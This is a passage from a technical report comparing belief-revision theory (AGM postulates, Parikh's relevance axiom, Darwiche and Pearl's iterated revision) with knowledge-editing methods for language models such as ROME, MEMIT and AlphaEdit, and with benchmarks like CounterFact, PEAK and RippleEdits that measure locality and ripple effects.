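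The axiom doesn't protect any beliefs within the affected part. Suppose someone believes that Arthur is an architect, that he grew up in Leeds or York, and that Paris is in France. She then learns that he is not an architect and didn't grow up in Leeds. The procedure in Parikh's proof keeps the belief about Paris but drops "Leeds or York", which she could have used to infer that Arthur grew up in York. Parikh notes that a better procedure can be substituted for the affected part. The axiom also stops protecting beliefs about one subject from news about another when the news links the two. If someone thinks that one country is hot and another is cold, and learns that their climates are very similar, the axiom doesn't settle which belief she should give up.

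A less obvious problem is that the axiom can protect too many beliefs. B and B → A generate the same belief set as B and A, because A implies B → A. The belief set therefore splits into a part about Arthur's schooling and a part about his occupation. If the believer learns that he is not an architect, she must keep B, even if B → A is more entrenched for her than B. If she learns that he never went to the school, she must still believe that he is an architect. For someone with a firm opinion on every question, each atomic sentence forms its own part, so when new information concerns only one atomic sentence, the axiom requires her to keep her opinions on all the others.

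Another of Parikh's examples shows that the result depends on which sentences count as atomic. His children Vikram and Uma have gone to a film together, and he believes that neither is home. He then finds Uma at home. If the atomic sentences are "Vikram is home" and "Uma is home", the axiom requires him to keep believing that Vikram is out. If they are "Uma is home" and "either both are home or neither is", he keeps the second and concludes that Vikram is home too. He starts with the same beliefs in both cases. Choosing the atomic sentences plays the same role as choosing a factorisation for a set of credences, and the beliefs don't determine either choice.

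### Keeping conditional beliefs through repeated revision

Editors often change a model more than once, but the AGM postulates don't restrict how a first revision may alter the believer's response to a second. Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl addressed this in 1997 by protecting *conditional beliefs*. Someone holds the conditional belief "q, given p" if she would believe q after revising by p. A ranking of possible worlds from most to least plausible can represent all her conditional beliefs. Revising by p then means believing whatever is true in all the most plausible worlds where p holds.

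In the four postulates below, K includes this ranking as well as the plain beliefs:

| Postulate | What it requires | Nearest probabilistic counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| 1. If q implies p, then (K ∗ p) ∗ q = K ∗ q | More specific news makes the earlier news redundant | Keeping probabilities conditional on cases within p |
| 2. If q implies not-p, then (K ∗ p) ∗ q = K ∗ q | Later news that contradicts the earlier news cancels it | Keeping probabilities conditional on cases within not-p |
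| 3. If K ∗ q implies p, so does (K ∗ p) ∗ q | Learning p first can't stop q from leading to belief in p | Not lowering P(p given q) |
| 4. If K ∗ q does not imply not-p, neither does (K ∗ p) ∗ q | Learning p first can't turn q into a reason to reject p | Not lowering P(p given q) |

The first two postulates preserve the order of worlds within p and within not-p. Probabilistic modularity is stricter within each of its cases because it preserves exact proportions, not just order. The third and fourth postulates prevent worlds where p is true from falling in the order relative to worlds where p is false, but they constrain only the direction of change, while modularity fixes the values.

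Together the postulates resemble a Jeffrey revision that raises P(p). None of them corresponds to Independence, because each starts from learning a plain fact rather than a conditional probability.

AGM theory has trouble accepting a conditional belief as new information. Suppose a hotel guest gives up her belief that the man in the next room is deaf. She now has reason to believe that practising the trumpet at night would wake him. If her belief set contained such conditionals, this contraction would have added a belief, but contraction is supposed only to remove beliefs. Gärdenfors proved that such conditionals conflict more generally with a set of plausible postulates for revision. Darwiche and Pearl avoid this conflict by storing conditional beliefs in the ranking, outside the belief set.

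Even with these postulates, the theory permits some poor responses. In an example from Darwiche and Pearl, someone sees an animal that appears to be a bird, and then sees that it is red. An expert tells her that it isn't a bird. She should still believe that it is red, but the postulates allow her to give this up. Jin and Thielscher add a postulate that requires her to keep it: if learning q alone would not have led her to reject p, she should still believe p after learning p and then q.

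In *Conflicts between Relevance-Sensitive and Iterated Belief Revision* (2008), Peppas, Fotinopoulos and Seremetaki proved that Parikh's relevance axiom, given the AGM postulates, is inconsistent with each of Darwiche and Pearl's four postulates for repeated revision. Two unrelated facts can show the conflict with the second postulate. Suppose a model believes that Arthur is an architect and that Barbara lives in Rome. One edit makes it believe that both are false, and a later edit restores the belief that Arthur is an architect. The second postulate requires the model to respond as if the first edit had never happened, and so to believe again that Barbara lives in Rome, but Parikh's axiom requires it to keep believing that she doesn't.

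Parikh's axiom gives the better answer here, because an editor who reverses one correction hasn't withdrawn the other. In *Strong Syntax Splitting for Iterated Belief Revision*, Kern-Isberner and Brewka extend splitting from sentences to whole belief states so that it also covers repeated revision.

### The standards compared on one edit

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.95 to Arthur having studied at the school (B). Its probability that he is an architect (A) is 0.98 if he studied there and 0.1 if he didn't, so P(A) is about 0.94. An edit then adds the fact that the school's students hardly ever become architects, which lowers P(A|B) to 0.02. In AGM theory, which uses sentences without probabilities, the closest equivalent is "if Arthur studied there, he is not an architect". In classical logic, this only rules out A and B both being true.

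| Belief | AGM postulates | AGM with Parikh's axiom | Modularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| He studied there and is an architect | Give up | Give up | Falls from 0.93 to 0.02 |
| He studied there | Open | Open | Stays at 0.95 |
| He is an architect | Open | Open | Falls from 0.94 to 0.02 |
| At least one of the last two | Open | Keep | Stays at 0.955 |
| Paris is in France | Open | Keep | Stays, if independent of Arthur's schooling and career |

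The fourth row in the Parikh column also relies on two supplementary AGM postulates, which Parikh leaves out. Rott showed that, given the six basic postulates, these two are equivalent to a rule about news of the form "p or q". The believer must respond as she would to p, respond as she would to q, or accept only what both responses have in common. The news here is equivalent to "he didn't study there or he isn't an architect". Under Parikh's axiom, she would keep A on learning not-B, and keep B on learning not-A. So whichever of the three responses she adopts, she still believes that one of the two is true.

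In AGM theory, the believer's ranking of worlds determines the choice between B and A. If the ranking follows the model's old credences, the most plausible remaining world is one where Arthur neither studied at the school nor became an architect, with a credence of 0.045. The next is one where he studied there and isn't an architect, with a credence of 0.019. So the model would conclude from news about the school's students that Arthur was never one of them. This is the Judy Benjamin problem in a form without probabilities. Darwiche and Pearl's first postulate preserves the order of these two worlds, but modularity reverses it.

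Contraction comes closer to Independence, at least for someone who believes B. Suppose she only withdraws B → A. By Recovery, adding it back would restore B, so her remaining beliefs must include "if B → A, then B", which is logically equivalent to B. So she still believes that Arthur studied there. But if she had believed that he didn't, she would have to give up that belief, because not-B implies B → A. Modularity keeps P(B) fixed in both cases.

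Modularity is the better guide for an edit to a conditional belief, provided the news carries no information about B. AGM theory is more useful for checking edits to plain facts. It rules out contradictions whatever the model's credences were, and with Parikh's axiom it also keeps beliefs about separate subjects unchanged.

### Language models and the postulates

*AGM-Bench*, from 2026, tests whether language models satisfy these postulates when they reason. Its 2,400 synthetic scenarios, of controlled logical complexity, cover six AGM-style postulates and those of Darwiche and Pearl. The seven models tested mostly satisfied Success and Consistency but systematically violated Inclusion and Preservation. Over several revisions, they kept retracted information and dropped beliefs that the new evidence didn't affect. Two models trained to reason, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did better on single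 revisions but got worse faster than ordinary chat models as the revisions continued. Both date from early 2025, so the results are a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

The benchmark uses "Preservation" for the stability of unrelated beliefs and lists Vacuity separately, so its Preservation is much closer to Parikh's axiom than to anything in the original theory. A model that forgets an unrelated fact after contradictory news fails the Preservation test without breaking any AGM postulate. Inclusion can fail only when the news is compatible with the old beliefs, and it fails when the model adopts a belief that does not follow from the old beliefs and the news together.

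*AGM-Bench* tests reasoning over text in the prompt without changing the model's weights. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) likewise distinguishes maintaining beliefs within a prompt from model editing, which changes knowledge stored in the parameters. A model that forgets an unrelated premise in a prompt still has its stored knowledge for the next conversation, but damage from a weight edit carries over to every later prompt.

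## How ROME, MEMIT and later weight edits protect other facts

A method that edits a model's weights needs a way to limit the effect on everything else. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer) and AlphaEdit are three widely studied methods that do this with linear algebra. Each samples the inputs that a weight matrix normally receives, then computes a change that stores the new fact while altering the matrix's outputs on that sample as little as possible.

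### A layer as a memory of keys and values

A GPT model represents each token of a text as a vector, called a hidden state, and updates it layer by layer. Every layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The feed-forward part multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, multiplies the result by a second matrix, and adds the output to the hidden state.

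ROME treats the second matrix, W, as a memory. Its input is a *key*, k, and its output is a *value*, v = Wk. Roughly, the key identifies a subject, such as the Space Needle, and the value carries information about it. The stored keys form the columns of a matrix K, and their values form the corresponding columns of V. ROME assumes that training has made the total squared error between WK and V as small as possible.

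Meng and colleagues chose which layer to edit using an experiment they call causal tracing. They gave GPT-2 XL 1,000 prompts about facts it knew and added random noise to the tokens of the subject's name, which cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Then they restored hidden states one at a time. Restoring the state at the last token of the name, in a middle layer, raised that probability by 8.7 percentage points on average, and the feed-forward parts contributed far more to this recovery than attention did. So ROME edits the feed-forward part of one middle layer, using the key at the last token of the subject's name.

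### How ROME chooses the key and the value

The key depends a little on the words before the subject's name. ROME therefore runs the model on a small set of texts, each made of random words followed by the name, and averages the inputs to W at the name's last token to get the key k\*.

GPT models process text from left to right, so words after the name can't affect the name's key. "Arthur Green studied at" and "Arthur Green works as an" therefore produce exactly the same key. If an edit gives that key a new value, the value is present when the model completes either prompt, and only later layers can distinguish the two facts.

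To find the new value, v\*, ROME leaves the weights alone for the moment. It puts a trial vector z in place of the layer's output at the subject's name and adjusts z by gradient descent to lower

L(z) = average of −log P_z(o\* | edited prompt) + λ × D(P_z, P).

Here P_z is the model's next-token distribution with z in place, P is the original distribution, and o\* is the new object. The first term falls as the new answer becomes more probable, and it is averaged over versions of the prompt with different random openings. The second term is relative entropy, the measure of change used in the Judy Benjamin puzzle. It compares the model's predictions after "[subject] is a" with and without z, and λ sets its weight.

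The second term is meant to prevent *essence drift*, Meng and colleagues' name for an edit that changes what kind of thing the subject is. It doesn't always work. After ROME edited GPT-2 XL to attribute the video game *Sonic Drift 2* to Microsoft, the model wrote that Microsoft had long used it as a standard for Microsoft Office.

The penalty can also discourage changes that should happen. If an edit makes the model nearly certain that Arthur went to the architecture school, the model should become more confident that he is an architect. That should change how it continues "Arthur Green is a", but the penalty applies to any such change.

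### The rank-one update

ROME now needs a new matrix, Ŵ, that returns v\* for the key k\* and fits the old keys and values as well as possible:

minimise ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk\* = v\*.

Write C for KKᵀ. Since W was already the best fit to the old pairs, it satisfies WC = VKᵀ. The constraint adds one term to this equation, so that ŴC = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ for some vector Λ. Subtracting the first equation from the second and multiplying by C⁻¹ gives

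Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

- W is the old matrix and Ŵ the edited one.
- k\* is the subject's key and v\* its new value.
- v\* − Wk\* is the change that the edit makes to the subject's value.
- C summarises which directions the stored keys point in, and how strongly.

The update is *rank-one* because it is a column vector multiplied by a row vector. Nobody has a list of all the keys stored in a model, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 keys computed on Wikipedia text. They used every token in the text, not just the names of subjects. The scale of C doesn't matter because it cancels out.

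### How much another fact changes

The formula also gives the side effect on any other key k. Multiplying the update by k shows that its value changes by

Ŵk − Wk = (v\* − Wk\*) × (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

The fraction measures the overlap between the two keys. It equals 1 for the edited key, which receives the whole change. Every other key receives some multiple of the same vector, so a fact whose key has a positive overlap with the edited key moves towards the new answer.

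Suppose keys have only two components, C is the identity matrix, the edited key is (1, 0) and another subject's key is (0.6, 0.8). The overlap is 0.6, so the other subject's value receives 60% of the change intended for the edited subject's value. Later layers transform the value nonlinearly before the model produces an answer, so the probability of any given answer need not change by 60%.

C matters when some keys are more common than others. Suppose that keys like (0.6, 0.8) are so frequent in the sample that C is the identity plus nine times kkᵀ for that key. The shares then become:

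| Other key | C is the identity | Keys like (0.6, 0.8) are common |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 60% | 9% |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 80% | 118% |

The common key is now well protected, but the side effect on the rare key has grown larger than the intended change. Minimising total error over a sample shifts the damage to keys that are rare in that sample. A score averaged over well-known facts could therefore miss damage to obscure ones.

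### MEMIT: many facts and several layers

ROME inserts one fact at a time. MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, inserts thousands together by dropping the demand that each new value be exact. It minimises one sum of squared errors over the old pairs and the new ones:

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

Δ is the change to the matrix, the columns of K₁ are the keys of the edited subjects, and R holds the gaps between their desired values and their current ones. C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over sampled keys, multiplied by a number, typically 15,000, that sets how much the old facts count relative to the new ones.

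*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024) describes ROME and MEMIT as optimising two versions of the same objective, preserving old outputs while memorising new ones. ROME treats memorisation as a strict constraint, while MEMIT minimises the memorisation error together with the preservation error.

MEMIT's softer version doesn't reduce the side effect of a single edit relative to the edit itself. In the two-component example with C₀ as the identity, the edited key gets only half of the desired change and (0.6, 0.8) gets 30%, which is still 60% of the edited key's change. MEMIT's advantage is that it can balance many edits against one another and against the old facts in one calculation.

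MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers, since smaller changes to each matrix tend to do less damage. In GPT-J it edits six layers, 3 to 8. It first finds the hidden state that the subject's name should have at layer 8 for the model to give the new answer. It then edits the layers in order, starting with layer 3. The edit to layer 3 closes a sixth of the gap between the current and desired states, the edit to layer 4 closes a fifth of what remains, and so on until the edit to layer 8 closes the rest. MEMIT recomputes the keys after each step, because changing one layer alters the inputs to the layers above it.

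### AlphaEdit: using directions the stored keys leave free

ROME and MEMIT trade some damage to old facts for accuracy on new ones. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tries to remove this trade-off. It takes keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia as the columns of a matrix K₀ and looks for directions orthogonal to all of them. A change to W that acts only on those directions leaves W's output for the protected keys unchanged.

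To find them, AlphaEdit splits K₀K₀ᵀ into perpendicular directions, each with a number (its eigenvalue) that measures how much the stored keys use it. A projection matrix P keeps the unused directions and deletes the rest. Replacing an update Δ with ΔP then gives

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀,

so the outputs for all the protected keys stay the same. Within this restriction, AlphaEdit fits the new facts as closely as it can, with one penalty for large changes and another for disturbing facts that it edited earlier.

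If the protected keys in the two-component example all point along (0.6, 0.8), the only free direction is (0.8, −0.6). The protected keys then receive none of the change, but a key along the free direction receives 125% of the change at the edited key. AlphaEdit is therefore the extreme case of the pattern in the table, with perfect protection inside the sample and a larger side effect outside it.

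In practice, the protection is approximate even inside the sample, because eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero and Fang and colleagues count a direction as unused if its eigenvalue is at most 0.01.

### Keys are not propositions

All three methods protect a matrix's outputs at sampled keys. Their formulas don't include the probability of one proposition given another, so they aren't designed for probabilistic modularity. An edit affects two facts together when their keys overlap, whether or not one fact is evidence for the other.

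In the earlier example, an edit raises the probability that Arthur went to the architecture school from 0.5 to 0.95. Under modularity, the probability that he is an architect should rise to 0.765. ROME writes one new vector at Arthur's name, chosen to make the school's name more probable after one prompt. The model's probability that he is an architect then depends on how later layers use that vector. An unrelated person whose key resembles Arthur's will also receive part of the change, although under modularity the model's beliefs about that person's schooling should stay the same.

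The difference also shows when one proposition has two wordings. A model should give the same credence to "Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook". But it retrieves the answer through the key for Tim Cook in the first case and the key for Apple in the second. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that both ROME and MEMIT need a separate edit for each wording.

### The original CounterFact scores

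Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false edits, to test ROME, and defined success, generalisation and locality for these edits. Each edit has about ten prompts about neighbours, which are nearby subjects for which the model's answers should stay the same. For an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower out of Paris, the neighbours might include the Louvre. Meng and colleagues chose such neighbours because they expected the neighbours' keys to be close to the edited subject's key.

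The measured damage to other facts depends heavily on which facts are tested. An older test set, zsRE, checks one random unrelated fact per edit. MEND, an earlier method that trains a second network to propose weight changes, barely changed GPT-2 XL's accuracy on those facts, from 24.2% to 24.1%. On CounterFact, MEND cut the score for neighbours from 78.1% to 37.9%.

These are the percentages that the papers introducing ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit reported on CounterFact:

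| Method and model | Number of edits | New answer | Paraphrases | Neighbours | Neighbours before editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | One at a time | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 78.1 |
| ROME, GPT-J | One at a time | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 | 83.0 |
| ROME, GPT-J | 10,000 | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 83.5 |
| MEMIT, GPT-J | 10,000 | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 83.5 |
| MEMIT, Llama 3 8B | 2,000, in batches of 100 | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 | 89.5 |
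| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B | 2,000, in batches of 100 | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 | 89.5 |

All the scores compare the probabilities of two answers, so a badly damaged model scores about 50% on everything. ROME's scores were already getting worse at 32 edits and were all about 50% after 10,000.

ROME scored much better than earlier methods on single edits, which made it seem that weight edits could be both general and precise. AlphaEdit's score for neighbours fell by more than 21 points on Llama 3, although Fang and colleagues describe the method as leaving preserved knowledge undisturbed. That guarantee covers the sampled keys, but nothing ensures that the keys of the ten neighbours lie within the directions the sample uses.

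### Mentioning the edited subject

The neighbour prompts in CounterFact don't mention the edited subject, so the edited key never appears in them. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) tests prompts that do contain it. Its benchmark, CounterFact+, puts the edited statement in front of each neighbour prompt. If the edit makes English the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux, the test prompt becomes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is", and the right answer is still French.

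| Model | Editing method | Neighbours, CounterFact | Neighbours, CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | None | 78% | 52% |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 76% | 14% |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 77% | 32% |
| GPT-J | None | 83% | 63% |
| GPT-J | Constrained fine-tuning | 79% | 54% |
| GPT-J | ROME | 79% | 33% |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 82% | 40% |

The unedited models also do worse on the longer prompts, probably because they tend to repeat a word they have just read, so it is fairer to compare edited and unedited models on the same prompts. ROME lowers GPT-J's score by 4 points on CounterFact and 30 on CounterFact+. Constrained fine-tuning, which retrains one layer and limits how far each weight can move, lowers it by 4 and 9 points, but it generalised poorly to paraphrases in the ROME experiments.

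In one demonstration, Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues used ROME to make a small GPT-2 model place the Louvre in Rome. Once a prompt mentioned the Louvre, the model also completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". They call such unintended associations "loud facts". These associations may arise because the new value enters the hidden state wherever the subject's name occurs, and attention can carry it to any later token. ROME's least-squares problem limits changes at other keys, but this interference comes from the edited key, whose value can change as much as the new answer requires.

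Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues also measured the relative entropy between the original and edited models' full next-token distributions, because comparing the probabilities of two answers can't detect a rise in a third, such as "Vatican". On GPT-J, this divergence was about 5 times as large on CounterFact+ as on CounterFact for ROME and 11 times as large for MEMIT, but only 1.6 times as large for constrained fine-tuning.

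### Other correct answers to the same question

Some edits should add an answer without removing any. When China hosted the Winter Olympics, it joined a list of hosts that already included France, the United States and South Korea. In *Neighboring Perturbations of Knowledge Editing on Large Language Models*, Ma, Ling and colleagues (2024) built the PEAK benchmark to test whether edits leave such lists intact. It contains 1,962 false additions and 993 true ones. The average question has about ten correct answers, ten "hard" false answers and ten random false answers. In the China example, the hard ones include Shanghai and Hong Kong, which are directly connected to China, and the random ones include Uruguay and Fiji.

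Before editing, Ma and colleagues removed answers until every remaining correct one was more probable than every remaining false one. After the edit they computed a forgetting score:

forgetting = 1 − (1 − F) × min(1, Q).

F is the weighted share of old correct answers that are now less probable than the most probable false answer. Q is the average probability of the old correct answers after the edit, divided by their average probability before it. If a fifth of the correct answers fall below a false one and their average probability halves, the score is 1 − (1 − 0.2) × 0.5 = 0.6. A matching noise score measures how far false answers have risen.

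With false additions to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and hard false answers, the results were:

| Method | Ordinary locality | Forgetting | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 94.4% | 93.1% | 82.5% |
| MEMIT | 92.1% | 94.3% | 84.1% |
| MEND | 47.5% | 35.4% | 33.5% |

Higher scores are better for locality and worse for the other two measures. The methods that score best on ordinary locality therefore do the most damage to the other answers. True additions did less harm, with forgetting scores on GPT-J of 60.5% for ROME and 50.2% for MEMIT.

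Part of the forgetting score is unavoidable because the probabilities of different continuations of one prompt can't add up to more than 1. With its original settings, ROME adjusts the value until the new answer has a probability of about 0.95 or it runs out of steps. Reaching 0.95 leaves only about 0.05 for all the other answers. The model's credence that France has hosted the Winter Olympics could be unchanged even though "France" has become a less probable continuation. PEAK measures text probabilities, so Q mixes this effect with loss of knowledge.

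The ranking part of the score is better evidence of damage, because an edit can raise the probability of "China" without moving "Hong Kong" above "France". Scores were worse with the hard false answers than with the random ones, so the edits seem to have also promoted things associated with the new answer.

Ma and colleagues reduced the damage by adding terms to the editing objective that keep the correct answers above the false ones and hold their probabilities steady. With these terms, ROME's forgetting score on Llama 2 fell from 93.1% to 43.1% and its noise score from 82.5% to 20.1%. Simply training on all the correct answers reduced forgetting to 50.3% but left noise at 64.9%. The added terms protect only answers that someone has listed in advance, which are again only a sample of the answers that should stay fixed.

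### Damage from repeated edits

Small side effects add up over many edits. Suppose each edit shifts some unrelated value by 1% of a full edit. After 2,000 edits, these shifts add up to about 45% of a full edit if they point in random directions, or 20 full edits if they all point the same way.

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, applied CounterFact edits to GPT-J one after another and found that the score for neighbours declined steadily with both ROME and MEMIT. With ROME, the model also forgot almost three times as many previously edited facts as it did with MEMIT.

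AlphaEdit postpones the decline. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated its tests of 2,000 edits and obtained almost the same scores for success, paraphrases and neighbours, including the drop for neighbours on Llama 3. They then continued to 10,000 edits. The percentage of successful edits was:

| Model | After 2,000 edits | After 5,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
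| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| GPT-J | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |

Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the unused directions may fill up at around 5,000 edits. That would explain the fall, but not GPT-J's return to 97.8%, because further edits can't free the directions that earlier edits used. They leave open whether the recovery is an evaluation error, and the figures for 5,000 edits could also be wrong for that reason.

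Their tests of general ability, run after every 1,000 edits, show accumulating damage more clearly. Before editing, Llama 3 8B scored above 0.8 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. Its score dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits and ended below 0.1. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, its score fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1. GPT-J's scores fell much less, though they started lower on several tasks.

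The edited models also wrote incoherent text after only 2,000 edits, even though their probability scores still matched the published ones. Suresh and Hariharan found a fault in the released code for generating text, but fixing it didn't restore the edited models' output. They couldn't tell whether the remaining problem came from the software or from the edits. Either way, comparing the probabilities of two answers isn't enough to show that a model still works.

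On two other models, Phi-3 and Gemma 2, AlphaEdit's success rate after 2,000 edits was only 49% and 45%, respectively. Gemma 2 rescales the feed-forward output before adding it to the hidden state. Suresh and Hariharan think this may invalidate the editing formulas, which assume that a change in the output carries over directly to the hidden state.

### Predicting which facts will change

If overlapping keys cause side effects, we should be able to predict the damage before making an edit. An earlier measure, GradSim, compares the gradients of two facts. It computes how every weight in the model would have to change to make each fact's answer more probable, then takes the cosine similarity of the two lists of changes. A high score means that strengthening one fact would change the weights in a way that also affects the other.

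Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, propose a measure called CLaRE that needs less compute. It is the cosine similarity between two subjects' hidden states, each taken at the last token of the subject's name, in the last layer that causal tracing identifies as important for recalling facts. CLaRE resembles the overlap formula with C set to the identity, but it compares hidden states instead of keys.

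To test both measures, they chose 1,000 pairs of facts for each of three models, edited one fact in each pair, and recorded how much the model's output for the other one changed. They repeated this with five editing methods, including ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit. One measure of change was the shift in the log-probability of the other fact's original answer. The rank correlations between predicted and actual shifts, where 1 is a perfect ordering, included these:

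| Model and editing method | GradSim | CLaRE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 8B, ROME | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit | 0.34 | 0.70 |

CLaRE did better in every combination tested. It also needs only about 16 kilobytes per fact for GPT-J, compared with 24 gigabytes for GradSim, so it can compare thousands of facts with one another.

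The correlations probably overstate how well CLaRE would do on randomly chosen facts, because Baser and colleagues selected their pairs to cover a wide range of shifts, which makes the pairs easier to rank correctly. Their results are also not fully consistent. For AlphaEdit on Llama 3, the main comparison gives a correlation of 0.88 with the overall shift in output, while a layer-by-layer analysis of the same pairs gives 0.65 for the same layer.

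CLaRE compares the representations of 11,427 facts and finds close links between facts that have little to do with each other. In GPT-J, Kate Winslet's British citizenship has a similarity above 0.7 with 1,257 other facts. One cluster contains 1,149 facts about 397 subjects, and 87.9% of its links connect facts about different subjects. These figures are based on similarity and don't measure the damage caused by edits, but they suggest that a locality test limited to the edited subject and its obvious neighbours would miss many of the facts at risk.

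CLaRE predicts how much an edit will change an answer, but it doesn't distinguish required ripple effects from unwanted ones. An editor could use it to find facts worth checking, but would still need the model's conditional probabilities to decide which of them should stay fixed.

Distance in meaning also matters in unlearning, which removes knowledge instead of replacing it. *RippleBench*, an unlearning benchmark, found that damage to other topics decreases with their semantic distance from the removed one. Unlearning aims to make a model worse at a whole subject and supplies no new fact from which other beliefs could follow, so a decline in damage with distance is a reasonable goal. It is not a reasonable goal for an edit, which should leave a closely related fact alone if the model treats the two as independent.

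## Tests of the consequences an edit should have

Locality tests check facts that an edit should not change. Other benchmarks check ripple effects, the changes in other answers that should follow from the edited fact. To build these benchmarks, researchers have to decide in advance which facts follow from which, and their decisions don't always agree with probabilistic modularity.

### How RippleEdits works

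Cohen and colleagues built a benchmark called RippleEdits from Wikidata, a public database of facts stored as triples. It has three groups of edits:

- 2,000 *recent* edits add true facts that changed in Wikidata after July 2022, too late for the models of the time to have learned them.
- 1,000 *random* edits replace a true object with a false one of the same type, such as London for the capital of France.
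- 1,000 *popular* edits do the same for subjects with heavily read Wikipedia pages.

To generate test questions, Cohen and colleagues chose 54 relations and, for each one, listed by hand the other relations that depend on it. The list for "mother", for example, includes sibling, aunt and uncle. A hand-written rule computes the new answer for each listed relation, and the subject's old answers for unlisted relations should stay the same. All questions concern facts within two steps of the edited subject or object, and each edit has about 19 to 27 questions on average.

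The questions test six criteria. Cohen and colleagues illustrate them with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe:

| Criterion | Example | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who is Carminowe's sibling? | Prince |
| Compositionality I | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Now includes Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Now includes Carminowe, because Prince founded it |
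| Subject aliasing | Who is the sibling of Prince Rogers Nelson? | Now includes Carminowe |
| Preservation | Who is Prince's sibling, other than Carminowe? | Still Tyka Nelson |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | Unchanged |

Before scoring a model, Cohen and colleagues drop every edit that failed and every question whose underlying facts the model didn't know beforehand. For instance, if an edit makes someone a woman's child, a model that can't name her other children can't work out that person's siblings. This filter left only 29% of the questions about recent edits for GPT-2 XL, but 87% of the questions about popular edits for the first LLaMA model. An answer counts as correct if the expected name appears anywhere in the next 20 tokens.

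### Scores from 2023 and later

The original experiments applied ROME, MEMIT and MEND to models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters. Average scores over the six criteria ranged from 38% to 66%, and stating the new fact in the prompt did better. Scores on aliases were at least 86.8% in every case, but accuracy on the other criteria was generally lower and varied a lot. On logical generalisation, ROME scored 53.8% for random edits to GPT-J but only 5.5% for edits about popular subjects, perhaps because a well-known subject has many more connected facts to update.

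Those models are now old, but recent methods have the same weak points. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, and *SUIT* (2025), which introduces an editing method of that name, each tested 100 popular edits. The percentages below set two of their results beside one from 2023:

| Criterion | MEMIT on GPT-2 XL, 2023 | MEMIT on Llama 3 8B, 2026 | AlphaEdit, in *SUIT* |
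|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | 6.7 | 19 | 21.0 |
| Compositionality I | 45.2 | 45 | 48.2 |
| Compositionality II | 21.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Subject aliasing | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Preservation | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Relation specificity | 24.3 | 65 | 59.7 |

The zeros for Compositionality II are consistent with how these methods store the new value at the subject's name, because a question about the founder of Paisley Park Records doesn't include Prince's name. That can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-2 XL scored 21.2%.

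The perfect scores for preservation are less impressive than they look, because when several old answers are correct, a model only has to name one. A model that could name only one of Prince's other siblings after the edit would still pass. There is also less than one preservation question per edit on average.

Both MEMIT columns average only over edits that succeeded, which makes them hard to compare. MEMIT succeeded on 44% of edits in Llama 3 and 99% in Qwen2.5, where logical generalisation was only 6%. Park and Jo show how such comparisons can mislead, using LLaDA, a diffusion model that generates text by filling in masked positions. When they improved the editing method, the share of edits that succeeded rose from 18% to 58%, and logical generalisation appeared to fall from 33% to 14%. But the improved method had succeeded on many more edits, and generally harder ones. On the nine edits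 that had suitable questions and succeeded with both versions, each version scored 33%.

Scores for the same method can also differ widely between papers. *SUIT* gives MEMIT 13.1% for aliases and 7.4% for preservation, while Park and Jo give it 100% for both. Counting failed edits as wrong answers could explain the lower scores, though other differences in set-up might also be responsible.

### Which answers modularity settles

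The sorting below is this report's analysis of Cohen and colleagues' benchmark in terms of probabilistic modularity. They didn't design their criteria around degrees of belief, and they don't report this sorting themselves.

Let B be the new fact and X any other claim. An edit that raises P(B) is a Jeffrey revision, which leaves P(X|B) and P(X|not-B) unchanged. If B makes X certain, X must become at least as probable as B. If X is independent of B in the model, P(X) must not change. In all other cases, the new P(X) depends on the model's conditional probabilities, which the edit request doesn't contain.

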